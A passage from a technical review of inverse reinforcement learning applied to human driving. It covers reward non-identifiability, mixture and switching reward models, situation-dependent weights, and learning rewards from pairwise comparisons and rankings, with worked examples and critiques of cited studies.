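An analyst who noticed the excess creeping could add a feature that equals 1 for creeping and 0 otherwise. With the two groups equal in size, a weight of 0 on speed and about −1.3 on creeping reproduces the 44%, 12% and 44% perfectly. This model is excellent by the usual tests, but it wrongly describes every driver as someone who dislikes straddling the lane line and doesn't mind whether they go first or yield.

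The error shows up only when the same driver merges again. A driver who went first at one ramp almost certainly has the weight of +4, and has an 85% probability of going first at the next. The improved single-reward model still predicts 44%, because it cannot use the first merge to update its prediction for that driver. Mixture and switching models, which allow several rewards, are meant to make this update possible.

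### Several rewards for the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data from one driver with a fixed objective, more than one reward function fits the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unaffected, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories.

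The simplest such change is scaling. The general form of the exponential model is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β × return)

where β measures how consistently the driver picks the better option. A weight of 4 with β = 1 gives exactly the same behaviour as a weight of 2 with β = 2. Wu and colleagues set β to 1, which costs nothing in accuracy, but it means that a large fitted weight could belong to a driver who cares a lot or to one who rarely slips.

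*Potential shaping* is harder to spot. Give each state a number Φ, its potential, and at every step add the change in potential to the reward:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole drive, leaving only the first and last. If all the trajectories start in the same state and the potential is zero at the end, every return shifts by the same amount, so the trajectories keep the same ranking and probabilities.

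Two possible rewards for a merging driver show why this can still matter. Under the first, the driver gets 1 point for pushing ahead, whether or not it works. Under the second, the driver loses 9 points for pushing ahead, because it is unpleasant, and gains 10 for getting in front. Yielding is worth 0 under both. On a dry ramp where pushing ahead always works, it is worth 1 point under either reward, so no amount of data from that ramp can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the ramp is icy and pushing ahead works only half the time. It is still worth 1 under the first reward, but under the second it is worth −9 + 0.5 × 10 = −4, so a car using the second reward should yield.

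The set of all rewards that fit is the *feasible reward set*. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write out its members explicitly. For a driver who chooses at random in the way the step-by-step version of the exponential model describes, every feasible reward has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × expected V(next state) + λ log π(a | s)

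Here π(a | s) is how often the driver takes action a in state s, λ measures how random the driver's choices are, and V can be any number for each state. With 1,000 states and three actions in each, a reward function has 3,000 numbers, and perfect knowledge of the driver's behaviour leaves 1,000 of them free. If the driver always takes the best action, the data reveal even less, because they show that the other actions were no better but not how much worse they were.

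Driving studies nonetheless report a single set of weights. They can do so because they consider only rewards that are weighted sums of a few features, which excludes nearly all of the feasible set before fitting starts. This is reasonable if the features are right, but then the researcher's choice of features has already determined much of the reward.

### Choosing one reward from the set

An engineer who wants to use a learned reward on a new road has to pick one of the rewards that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing approaches by what they optimise. Many methods take any reward that fits, with no guarantee that it is the right one. A more cautious method, which Lazzati and Metelli proposed earlier, chooses the policy whose worst shortfall under any feasible reward is smallest, but it can be overly conservative and hard to compute. Others minimise the average shortfall,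 which requires deciding how much each reward should count.

Counting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally seems neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli proved that it can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. They constructed a different set in which every policy they consider gets equal weight, and calculated the average of the feasible rewards inside it. For the exponential model, the result after rescaling is simply

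r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

For the driver with a weight of +4, that gives rewards of −0.14 for going first, −2.14 for creeping and −4.14 for yielding. Each action's reward depends only on how often the driver took it.

In the original environment, planning with this reward also produces the best policy for the driver's real one. But it doesn't carry over to new environments as people usually hope a reward will. Lazzati and Metelli tested their average rewards on small grids in which they reversed the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the program right. In squares the expert had visited, the resulting policies tended to repeat the expert's usual actions, even though the arrows now had the opposite effect. Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier work had already found that the logarithmic reward could fail in new environments.

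This weakens the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a copied policy. Without further assumptions, the even-handed choice of reward is close to copying the policy. The result covers only problems small enough to list every state. A few well-chosen features might transfer much better, but the advantage would then come from those features.

### Preferences or mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the analyst knows how drivers turn their objectives into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe an agent as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is any rule, good or bad, for turning rewards into behaviour.

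A driver who yields 87% of the time could have a weight of −4 on speed and β = 1. The same driver could have a weight of +4 and β = −1, which describes somebody who likes speed but acts against that preference. The driver could also have no preferences and a planner that just produces yielding. All three explanations make identical predictions in every situation, so observing more merges can't tell us which is right.

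The second and third explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple theories doesn't exclude them. For any behaviour, there are absurd pairs of planner and reward that are almost as simple as the simplest pair that could produce it. A sensible account of a person's real biases and wishes is likely to be more complicated than these. They concluded that an analyst has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that these assumptions can't be derived from behaviour.

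In driving, the problematic cases are realistic. A new driver may want to go first but freeze when another car draws level. Maximum-entropy IRL would infer a preference for yielding, because it assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer the more reward they lose. Overestimating the chance of a crash causes the same problem, because it can produce the same behavior as a strong dislike of crashing.

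People still learn what drivers want every day by assuming, for example, that hardly anybody crashes on purpose. But that assumption comes from general knowledge about people, and a different assumption would lead to a different reward from the same recording.

### What single rewards have achieved on the road

Single-reward IRL has worked well for predicting and imitating driving. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) used it to tune a planner on a Volkswagen prototype. The planner generated about 4,000 candidate trajectories per planning cycle and scored them on 12 features, such as jerk and distance from the lane centre. On separate test segments, learning from human drives cut the average distance between the planner's choice and the human's by 73% on straight roads and 43% on curves, compared with random starting weights. Compared with starting weights that an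 expert had tuned by hand, the reductions were 22% and 4%. The method could therefore replace most of the expert's work. The researchers turned off the detection of other road users and recorded static scenes, so the learned reward doesn't cover merging or yielding.

During training, Rosbach and colleagues also tracked the difference in value between the planner's trajectories and the human's, which fell by 63% on straight roads and 67% on curves. They calculated the values with the learned reward because they had no true one, so setting every weight to zero would have given a perfect score by reducing the difference to zero.

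Wu and colleagues studied interaction directly, at American roundabouts. They learned one reward from 80 drives with no interaction and another from 150 merges, both using hand-picked features, then predicted 33 new drives without interaction and 83 new merges. The mean distance from the human's path was 0.21 metres without interaction and 0.066 metres for merges. A deep-learning method, which had to find its own features, was off by 3.73 and 1.53 metres. At merging sites with a different layout, the errors rose to 0.74 and 0.072 metres with hand-picked features, and to 46.70 and 4.69 metres with the deep method. This is good evidence that a reward built from sensible features can transfer, although the small training set handicapped the deep method. Wu and colleagues also define a drive's alternatives as trajectories with the same start and goal conditions, which may partly explain the small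 errors.

Their two rewards imply different driver preferences. With the weight on forward acceleration set to 1, the weight on jerk was 0.363 without interaction and 0.007 for merges. Because they rescaled each feature by its largest value in the data, part of this fiftyfold difference may come from the units. Both rewards predicted well, but a reader couldn't use them to tell how much American drivers mind jerk.

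Huang, Wu and Lv's results show how a missing feature can look like a difference between drivers. With all their features, personal weights reduced the average error by 0.61 metres compared with shared weights. When they removed the feature that measures how much a manoeuvre forces other cars to slow down, the error rose by 0.73 metres with shared weights, to 3.41, but by only 0.13 metres with personal weights. The apparent benefit of personal weights doubled to 1.21 metres, though the drivers were the same. Personal weights can evidently compensate for missing features, so their success is weaker evidence that drivers' aims differ than it seems. Huang, Wu and Lv also caution that their reward only ranks candidate trajectories and may not work as a reward for reinforcement learning.

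Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied city driving recorded by Waymo in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*. In 2,246 test scenes, the best of their planner's top three choices was 2.78 metres from the recorded position after five seconds, compared with 7.59 metres for a rule-based model. A neural network that scored the same candidates without readable weights was 2.91 metres away. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate without giving the same account of what the driver wants.

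It is also unclear whether that driver was human. Huang, Liu and colleagues call the data human driving, but they trained the reward only on the car labelled as self-driving in each scene, because those tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. Waymo's software may have been driving that car for some or all of the time. We therefore can't tell from the fit whether the reward reflects a human driver's preferences or the software's cost function.

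More recent work often makes maximum-entropy IRL one part of a larger system. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) cites several studies that apply it to end-to-end driving, where one network handles everything from sensor data to control, and lists interpretability and the demand for data as open problems for IRL. In Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, the method estimates one number for each nearby car, an angle α that says how the driver weighs their own interests against other people's:

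reward = cos α × own reward + sin α × others' reward

The system uses an angle to represent how a driver weighs their own interests against others', from 0° for a purely selfish driver to 45° for one who counts both equally. It updates the angle as the car moves and passes it to a generative network that predicts the next five seconds. On the NGSIM highway recordings, the average error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.35 metres for the best competing method.

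Zhou and colleagues illustrate the angle with a merge on Interstate 80. The angle for the driver in the target lane starts near 0°, climbs to about 135° while the other car moves in, and drops back to about 22° once it has merged, within several seconds. They interpret this as a selfish driver becoming strongly altruistic and then selfish again. But the cosine of 135° is −0.71, so at the peak this driver would be trying to make their own trip worse. The driver's car was doing about 7 metres per second at the start and sped up when the road ahead cleared, so it may just have been stuck in slow traffic. A number that summarises the car's recent motion can improve a forecast whether or not the driver's generosity changed.

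## Inverse reinforcement learning with several rewards

To predict a driver's next merge from the last one, an analyst has to allow for several reward functions and infer which one the driver was following. The main methods differ in when they let the reward change. Mixture models keep one reward for each driver or trajectory, while switching models let it change partway through a record. Situation-dependent models vary the reward's weights with the scene around the car.

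### Sorting drivers and learning rewards together

A mixture model has k reward functions and an unknown assignment of drivers to them. The analyst could estimate either the rewards or the assignment if the other were known, so they start with guessed rewards, assign each driver to the reward that best explains their driving, update each group's reward with maximum-entropy IRL, and repeat the last two steps. This procedure is called *expectation-maximisation* (EM), and Babes and colleagues applied it to IRL in 2011.

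The expectation step calculates zᵢⱼ, the probability that driver i follows reward j:

zᵢⱼ = αⱼ × P(record of driver i | wⱼ) / Σₗ αₗ × P(record of driver i | wₗ)

Here wⱼ and αⱼ are the current estimates of reward j's weights and of the share of drivers who follow it. The maximisation step refits each reward j to all the drivers, counting driver i as a fraction zᵢⱼ of a driver, and updates the shares.

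On the ramp where half the drivers have a weight of +4 on speed and half have −4, suppose each driver merges twice. The analyst starts by guessing a weight of +1 for the first group, −1 for the second, and equal shares. Under these guesses, the probability of belonging to the first group is 88% for a driver who went first both times, 73% for one who went first once and crept once, and 12% for one who yielded twice. The analyst then counts each driver in proportion to this probability, which gives the first group an average speed of 0.81. A weight of about 2.2 reproduces that average, and by symmetry the second group's weight is about −2.2. Two more rounds move the weights to ±3.6 and then ±3.97.

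The result depends on the starting guesses. If both weights start at 0, every driver is equally likely to belong to either group, so both refits give 0 again and the weights never change. Larger problems have less obvious bad starting points, so analysts usually try many random guesses and keep the best result. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet used 20 random starts in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015).

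Observing a second merge per driver also helps to tell models apart. With one merge per driver, the data show only that 44% went first, 12% crept and 44% yielded. Three models predict those figures: equal groups at +4 and −4, a mixture with 56% of drivers at +3 and 44% at −6.2, and a single reward with an extra feature for creeping. The share of drivers who go first both times would be 38% under the equal groups, 35% under the unequal ones and 19% under the single reward. A modest sample would rule out the single reward, but telling 38% from 35% on that share alone would take about a thousand drivers.

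### Ten drivers on a simulated highway

One driving experiment gives a good idea of what a mixture can do with real people. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) later reused its data. Ten people each drove 50 stretches of 40 seconds on a simulated three-lane highway, about five and a half hours in total across the group. A controller managed speed and following distance, so the drivers chose only when and in which direction to change lane. The reward had three features, which penalized leaving a free right lane unused, each lane change, and being close to the car ahead. The last feature also stands in for speed, because the controller slows down behind other cars.

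The researchers used a version of IRL that doesn't require a simulator or solving for the best policy. It relies on the fact that if a policy is already the best one for some reward, small changes to it don't raise the return. They first fitted a small neural network to each driver's lane choices. Then they estimated how nudging the network's parameters would change the expected total of each feature, and looked for nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and make those changes cancel out. For example, if a nudge would add 2 units of lane-change penalty and remove 1 unit of closeness penalty, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 balance them.

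The driver of each drive was known, so EM assigned drivers, rather than individual drives, to rewards. With four rewards, it grouped together three drivers who kept right except to overtake, and another five who rarely used the right lane and cared mostly about having a clear road ahead. The remaining two drivers each got their own reward. One tended to keep right but changed lanes rarely and slowly, and the other moved right as soon as there was room.

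The researchers then used the network that imitated one driver to predict the lane choices of others in the same group, and it often predicted them badly. They see this as an advantage of IRL, because people with the same aim can have different habits, and a cloned policy copies the habits. That is a reasonable reading if the drivers in each group share an aim. But the cloned policies would also predict other drivers badly if three features were too few to distinguish drivers' aims, so that the groups mixed people who wanted different things.

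Each group's members scored higher on their group's reward than the other drivers did, which is some evidence that the groups are real. However, EM assigns each driver to the group whose reward best fits their behaviour, so the method partly guarantees this result. The researchers also trained new policies on the learned rewards, and these generally scored highest. For the five clear-road drivers, training failed and the new policy scored lowest, although the reward may have been fine.

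Grouping the drivers only by their average feature totals gave a different result. It put two of the clear-road drivers with the three who kept right and split off another clear-road driver whose totals were unusual. Two drivers can have similar totals because they want the same thing or because they met similar traffic, and averages alone don't separate these cases.

Lazzati and colleagues used the same recordings to check whether one hand-written reward could explain each driver's behaviour. Their method uses the feasible set, the rewards under which that behaviour is optimal, and allows for what the data don't show about how traffic responds. It accepts the reward if the driver's choices are optimal even under the least favourable assumptions about that response, rejects it if they are not optimal even under the most favourable ones, and otherwise leaves the question undecided.

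The hand-written reward had penalties for a car ahead, for lane changes and for the state of the right lane. The method rejected this reward for four drivers and was inconclusive for the other six. Those four made up two of the earlier groups, the three who kept right and one of the two loners. Two quite different analyses therefore separated these four drivers from the other six, which makes it more likely that the two sets really did drive differently.

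This is still weak evidence about what the drivers wanted. The hand-written reward passed for none of them, while a reward for doing whatever each driver did passed for all ten. To make the calculation manageable, Lazzati and colleagues compressed 25 measurements into 80 coarse states, which recorded which of the three directions were free, whether the car was changing lane, and its speed in five steps. Situations that a driver treats differently can end up in the same state, which they note made the drivers look more random. They also say that their reward differs slightly from the original. They describe theirs as penalising a right lane that is *not* free, while the original penalised ignoring a free right lane. Since three of the four rejected drivers were the ones who kept right, that difference could have affected the outcome.

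There is a more general reason why it is hard for a reward to pass. Lazzati and colleagues proved that when all the data come from one driver who always acts the same way in the same state, a reward can pass only if the driver's action earns at least as much *immediately* as every alternative. The analyst therefore can't certify from these data that a driver dislikes pushing ahead but does it to get in front. That would require knowing what happens after the actions this driver avoids, and the analyst can learn some of that from other drivers' records.

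### Grouping first and fitting afterwards

EM refits every reward in every round, which is slow when each fit takes a lot of computation. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) groups trajectories by their features and then learns one reward per group. This assumes that similar features reflect similar rewards, which the ten-driver experiment gives some reason to doubt.

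They also tested a version without groups, which learns a separate reward from every training trajectory. To predict a new trajectory, it averages the rewards of the training trajectories with the most similar features, giving more weight to closer matches.

The first test used 2,000 artificial trajectories, each generated by a controller that traded accuracy against effort. The trade-off values formed two clusters, centred on 4 and 0.4. The second test used 270 real trajectories from a German and an American roundabout, in which drivers interacted little with others. Of these, 210 were used for training and 60 for testing. The features were acceleration, jerk and departure from a desired speed. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions.

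| Rewards | Artificial data | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 0.056 m | 9.91 m |
| One per group | 0.0098 m (two groups) | 8.67 m (three groups) |
| Average of nearest neighbours | 0.0032 m (one neighbour) | 6.46 m (19 neighbours) |

Using separate groups cut the error by more than 80% on the artificial data, which contained two groups, but by only 13% at the roundabouts. Real drivers may not fall into three neat groups, or three features may not describe them well enough. Nearest neighbours did better, cutting the error by 35%.

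Adding neighbours had opposite effects in the two tests. On artificial data, each neighbour after the first made the predictions worse. At the roundabouts, predictions improved as Sun and colleagues added neighbours, and were best with 19. They attribute this to the real data being noisy and sparse. A reward learned from one person's single trip round a roundabout is evidently unreliable, so averaging it with 18 others improves the predictions even though the average reflects that driver less closely.

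Ten students who knew the technology then watched videos in two studies. In one, they watched driving generated from the group rewards and said whether the driver was mainly tracking a desired speed, minimising acceleration or doing neither. Their answers matched the groups well, so the rewards produce recognisably different driving, but the students weren't judging what the *recorded* drivers had wanted. In the other, they compared simulated drives with the real one and chose those from the new methods more often than those from the single reward. This is better evidence of realism, though the panel was small.

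*HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a more recent system, also sorts drivers before learning their rewards. It uses drone recordings of highway traffic to create varied simulated drivers for testing automated cars. It classifies each vehicle by the share of time it spent at low, medium or high risk, where risk depends on the vehicle's headway (the gap ahead divided by its own speed) and how fast it was closing that gap. It then runs maximum-entropy IRL on each group. The next table gives three of the ten weights.

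| Group | Vehicles | Speed | Jerk | Headway to the car in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7,776 | −1.36 | −3.28 | −0.52 |
| Cautious | 2,297 | −2.86 | −2.82 | 0.17 |
| Aggressive | 7 | −4.41 | 6.19 | −1.30 |

The headway weights look sensible, since the aggressive group has the most negative one. But taken literally, the speed weights would mean that aggressive drivers dislike speed the most and normal drivers dislike it the least. Wang and colleagues fitted ten weights to only seven aggressive vehicles, so I wouldn't rely much on any of the weights in that row. The grouping also depends on traffic, since headways shrink in a queue whatever the driver wants.

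Simulated drivers may only need to behave differently from one another to be useful as test traffic. The drivers that Wang and colleagues trained did so, and when they were mixed in the original proportions, their gaps and headways closely matched the recordings. Their speeds matched less well and peaked at about 40 metres per second instead of 35, even though all three rewards penalise speed. In a test on unseen recordings, the normal driver reached the end of the road 91% of the time but collided 6.9% of the time, which is far too often for a faithful model of people.

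### When the reward changes during a drive

Nguyen and colleagues' switching model has a hidden reward at every time step and learns the probability of moving from each reward to each other one. That probability can depend on what the driver encounters. With two rewards, it takes the form

P(relaxed driver becomes hurried) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bx)))

where x might be minutes of delay. If a is −5 and b is 1, the chance at each step is 0.7% with no delay and 50% after five minutes. The analyst doesn't choose a and b, because EM learns them along with the reward weights.

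The expectation step now calculates the probability of each reward at each moment, using everything the driver did before and after it. The maximisation step refits the rewards and the switching probabilities. Afterwards, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of rewards, which divides the record into segments. If the analyst forbids switching, the model reduces to Babes and colleagues' mixture.

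In one test, a program crossed a five-by-five grid and had a 27% chance of turning back whenever it met a barrier. Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that visited one particular barrier square. The model still predicted the switching there accurately, because it had learned that barriers cause switching rather than a separate probability for each square.

They also applied the model to GPS traces from 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination. It learned one reward for driving directly to the destination and another for detouring along two particular roads. Drivers following the direct reward almost never switched. Drivers following the detour reward tended to keep it at low speed and switch at high speed. In one trace, the taxi drove slowly up a slip road under the detour reward, then switched to the direct reward after turning onto a flat, faster road.

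The switching model fit the traces better than the mixture did. But the score was averaged over all 59 traces, including those used for fitting, which favors the switching model because it contains the mixture as a special case. The inferred change of objective on the slip road is also ambiguous, because the driver's surroundings changed at the same moment. A single reward with better features for hills and traffic might account for it.

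One answer to the argument that several rewards always amount to a single reward with the mode added to the state comes from the model's drivers, who plan as if their current reward will last. They do this because they learn about what triggers a switch, such as a toll coming into effect, only when they reach it. They never maximise the combined reward, so it would predict their behaviour badly. Real drivers may be less short-sighted about their own moods; for example, somebody who knows that traffic makes them impatient may leave early.

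Another way to handle change is to look for the moments when it happened. The researchers behind the ten-driver experiment divided a long record into T pieces and searched for the best places to cut it into k periods, each with its own reward. If F(u, t) measures how well one reward explains pieces u + 1 to t, then the best score for the first t pieces is

best(k, t) = maximum over u of [best(k − 1, u) + F(u, t)]

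This finds the best cuts without trying every combination, but the analyst still has to solve an IRL problem for every possible period, and the number of periods is on the order of T². A 73-second record cut into one-second pieces would require solving more than 2,600 problems, many with hardly any data.

The test case for the method was the operator of the dam at Lake Como in northern Italy, not a driver. The operator has to balance preventing floods on the shore against supplying water to farms downstream and limiting the risk of drought. Using 65 years of daily records, split by year, the method found five periods with different weights on these goals. Between 1989 and 2002, after a record flood in 1987, flood control had 94% of the weight. From 2003, when severe droughts began, flood control had no weight and drought risk had 59%.

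These changes make historical sense, although the researchers wondered why the flood period began in 1989 instead of 1988. They chose five periods partly because five was the easiest number to interpret. Drivers would be harder to analyse, because their moods presumably recur. The method fits each period from scratch, so a driver who was hurried, then relaxed, then hurried again would get three rewards. A switching model would learn a single reward from both hurried stretches.

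### Weights that follow the scene

*A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (Rosbach, 2024) describes a system in which a neural network sets new reward weights each time the car plans. The planner first samples about 5,000 possible trajectories. The network takes the actions and features of all these trajectories as input and outputs one set of weights. Together, these inputs describe where the car can go and what each route would involve. The planner then scores the same trajectories with those weights and picks the best.

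Training needs no labels such as "turn" or "traffic light". It uses the same gradient as ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, the observed features minus the expected ones. The gradient adjusts the network that produces the reward weights, rather than adjusting those weights directly. The training data came from fifteen minutes of driving in Hamburg, which provided roughly 5,000 planning cycles and included no moving objects.

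Rosbach compared the network with an EM mixture and with separate linear rewards for lane following, stopping and starting, sharp turns, and turns combined with a stop. The separate rewards had an advantage because the system was given the type of situation in advance. The network matched the human's driving about as closely as they did without this information. For plain lane following, constant weights worked best, while the network kept adjusting its weights unnecessarily.

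This is useful for a planner that has to handle a whole city, but it doesn't make the driver's objectives multi-modal. The network always gives identical scenes the same weights, so it is in effect one reward that takes circumstances as input. If nothing in the scene distinguishes the ramp's +4 drivers from its −4 drivers, the network will learn 0, just as a single reward does. It could distinguish them only if its input included something about the driver, such as how they handled the previous ramp.

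The changing weights are also poor evidence that people's priorities change at every junction, because the weights may only be compensating for features missing from the planner.

### How many rewards to allow

Adding a reward to a mixture almost always improves the fit to the data it learned from, so an analyst can't choose the number of rewards, k, just by maximizing that fit. A common practice is to plot the fit against k and look for an "elbow" where the gains become small. For the dam, the researchers found an elbow at around four or five periods and needed people who knew the lake to judge which was reasonable.

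Another sign of too many rewards is that an extra one closely resembles an existing one. Nguyen and colleagues tried three rewards on the taxi data, found that two were similar, and went back to using two. In the ten-driver experiment, the rewards beyond the fourth also had weights close to those already found. In 2012, Choi and Kim proposed a mixture that doesn't require choosing k, the number of rewards, in advance, because its prior allows new groups to form as the data require.

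All of these methods assume that drivers fall into distinct groups. Suppose instead that drivers' weights on speed are spread evenly between −4 and +4. Fitting a mixture of two rewards will still produce two groups, one on each side of zero, and give each driver a probability of belonging to each. Fitting three rewards will add a middle group. These groups are acceptable summaries, but a designer would be wrong to conclude from the two-reward fit that there are two kinds of driver.

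If preferences do form a continuous range, a designer may want a setting that can be adjusted continuously instead of a fixed list of options. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) starts with only two sets of demonstrations, such as one from an expert who favours speed and one from an expert who favours saving energy. Blending the two datasets in various proportions tends to produce policies near a weighted average of the two, which can be a bad compromise, as creeping is at the ramp.

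Kim and colleagues instead learn a reward from each dataset and then look for rewards in between. Each new reward must lie at chosen distances from the two previous ones, using a measure that ignores differences such as scale and potential shaping. They repeat this to fill in the range, then train one model that takes the desired trade-off as an input. On a simple simulated car task, they measured how much of the range of good trade-offs the resulting policies covered. These policies scored 5.89, compared with 6.06 for policies learned with true rewards and 5.01 for the best competing method.

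This removes the need to choose k, but it requires two datasets that each reflect a different known priority, and ordinary traffic recordings aren't sorted that way. A trade-off between speed and energy also can't represent a driver whose main concern is a child asleep in the back.

Each additional reward also leaves less data for estimating the others. Wang and colleagues' seven aggressive vehicles are an extreme case, but similar shortages are likely because the drivers a car most needs to anticipate are often the rarest. A mixture can share information between groups by assigning each driver partly to several of them, and the nearest-neighbour method shares it by averaging, but both make rare drivers look more like common ones.

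Differences in skill can also produce a separate group in the fitted mixture. In the ten-driver experiment, the researchers' network struggled to predict one driver, who seemed to respond less consistently to the same situation. A less practised driver who misses gaps will have different features from an expert with the same aims, and a mixture that assumes everyone is equally consistent can only account for the difference by adding another reward. Fitting a separate consistency parameter for each driver would help, but, as with a single reward, scaling up the weights has the same effect on choices as making the driver more consistent.

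### Recognising the mode in time

An automated car at a ramp has a few seconds to work out what the driver in the next lane wants. Accurate rewards for hurried and relaxed drivers are of little use if the car can't tell which applies until the merge is over.

Suppose hurried and relaxed drivers are equally common, and each half-second observation is 1.5 times as likely to come from a hurried driver as from a relaxed one. After n observations, the odds that the driver is hurried are 1.5ⁿ to 1. The car needs six observations, or three seconds, to be more than 90% sure, which leaves it three seconds to act in a six-second merge.

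Now suppose the driver also has a 10% chance of changing mode every half-second. Older evidence then counts for less, because the driver may have switched since. The car's confidence levels off at about 83% and never reaches 90%. A switching model may describe people more accurately than a mixture but leave the car less certain about the driver beside it.

Sun and colleagues handle the problem by choosing a reward from only the last few moments of a car's movement. In training, they assume one fixed reward for each demonstration. On the road, their method finds the group or neighbours whose features are most similar to the car's recent movement, and predicts with their reward until the next update. They say this can follow a driver whose objective changes, but they never trained or tested the method on drivers whose objectives were known to have changed. A driver slowing for a sharp bend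 may briefly have the features of a cautious one, so the method could register a change of objective when only the road had changed.

If a car changes its estimate of the other driver at every planning cycle, it may start to merge, brake, and then start merging again. Rosbach had a similar problem with the car's own weights and observed that it is hard in practice to tell when a new situation has begun, because one blends into the next. Rosbach proposed a network that considers several planning cycles together and learns when to respond quickly and when to persist. Rosbach tested it on an oval track with other vehicles and no separate collision check, so a badly timed change of weights could have caused a crash.

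## Learning rewards from comparisons and rankings

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from what drivers did. An engineer can instead show people two drives and ask which is better. People can judge drives they would never produce. This helps most with crashes, which are rare in recorded traffic, because anyone can watch a simulated collision and rank it below creeping onto the lane line. Asking also avoids assuming that people want a car to drive as they do, which was often false of the students in Basu and colleagues' simulator.

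A drawback of learning from comparisons is that each answer provides little information. It shows which of two drives a person preferred, and that person was usually watching a video, without the time pressure that someone on a real trip might feel.

### From choices to a reward

The standard model of such choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952. It gives each drive a utility u and assumes that

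P(A preferred to B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

This is the exponential model of maximum-entropy IRL with only two trajectories to choose from. The probability of preferring one to the other depends only on the difference in their utilities. With weights of 3, 1 and −1 on progress, gap and jerk, going first scored 14 in the merge table, creeping 13 and yielding 9. A judge with those weights prefers going first to creeping 73% of the time, and to yielding more than 99% of the time.

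Training looks for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. If utility is a weighted sum of features, each answer moves the weights by

step size × (1 − P) × (features of the preferred drive − features of the other)

where P is the probability that the current weights gave to that answer, so surprising answers move the weights most. Suppose all three weights start at zero and a judge prefers yielding to going first. P is 0.5, and the difference in features is −3 for progress, +3 for gap and −1 for jerk. A step size of 0.1 changes the weights to −0.15, 0.15 and −0.05, and the model now gives the same answer a probability of 72%.

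The analyst also has to decide what people are judging. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe two common assumptions. People may compare the total reward in each clip, or they may compare *regret*, which is how far the decisions in each clip fell short of the best available. If one clip shows a car driving perfectly in a traffic jam and another shows a car wandering slightly on an empty road, a judge of total reward may well prefer the empty road, while a judge of regret prefers the traffic jam. If people judge by regret and the analyst assumes total reward, the fitted "reward" measures how good each action is compared with the best one. Maximising it still gives the right policy on the same road, but, like the logarithmic reward in Lazzati and Metelli's grids, it may not transfer to a different road.

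### What pairs conceal

Suppose half the judgements rank three ways to merge in the order "go first, creep, yield" and the other half reverse it. Pairwise comparisons then produce a three-way tie, as with the hurried and relaxed drivers earlier. A single indifferent judge who answers at random produces the same tie. More comparisons won't distinguish the two cases unless someone records which answers came from the same judge.

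Full rankings separate the two cases immediately.

| Ranking, best first | One indifferent judge | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Go first, creep, yield | 17% | 50% |
| Go first, yield, creep | 17% | 0% |
| Creep, go first, yield | 17% | 0% |
| Creep, yield, go first | 17% | 0% |
| Yield, go first, creep | 17% | 0% |
| Yield, creep, go first | 17% | 50% |

A ranking works because all its comparisons come from one person in one frame of mind. Several pairwise comparisons from the same person would also work, but only if that person's objective stayed fixed between questions.

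### Learning a mixture from rankings

Myers and colleagues, whose definition of a multi-modal reward as a mixture came up earlier, built a method around this idea. They model a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks a favourite from all the options, with probabilities that grow exponentially with reward, then picks a favourite from those left, and so on. This is the *Plackett–Luce model*, and with only two options it reduces to Bradley–Terry. For a judge with weights of 3, 1 and −1, the probability of ranking going first, then creeping, then yielding is

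e¹⁴ / (e¹⁴ + e¹³ + e⁹) × e¹³ / (e¹³ + e⁹) = 0.73 × 0.98 = 0.71

A judge with the weights on progress and gap swapped would give this ranking with a probability of about 0.0001. If each kind of judge supplies half the data, the ranking should appear about 36% of the time.

Whether rankings reveal the whole mixture depends on how many options each one contains. Myers and colleagues use a theorem by Zhao, Piech and Xia, which says that rankings of K options are enough to identify a mixture of M reward functions if

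M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. The theorem therefore covers two rewards when judges rank six options, and up to six rewards when they rank eight. "Identify" here means that, outside some exceptional cases, only one set of shares and rewards fits unlimited data, ignoring any constant added to each reward. The theorem doesn't cover two rewards with only three options. Rankings of the three merges can show that the judges aren't all indifferent, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that those rankings determine each group's rewards and share of the data.

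The algorithm starts with a broad prior over the weights and shares, and updates it after every ranking. It can't calculate the updated distribution exactly, so it draws samples from it, each a guess at both reward functions and their shares. It then looks for the six trajectories whose ranking would provide the most information. In the best set, each sample gives one ranking a high probability, but that ranking differs between samples, so the actual answer will rule many of them out. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the algorithm picks one question at a time, which isn't guaranteed to come close to the best sequence.

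Myers and colleagues tested this on a simulated lunar lander and on recordings of a robot arm putting a banana on a shelf. In simulation, they created 100 pairs of judges with random weights and gave the learner 15 rankings from each pair. The error of a two-reward model fell as the learner received more rankings. A single-reward model's typical error hardly changed, and its average error grew, mostly because of pairs in which the two judges had very different weights.

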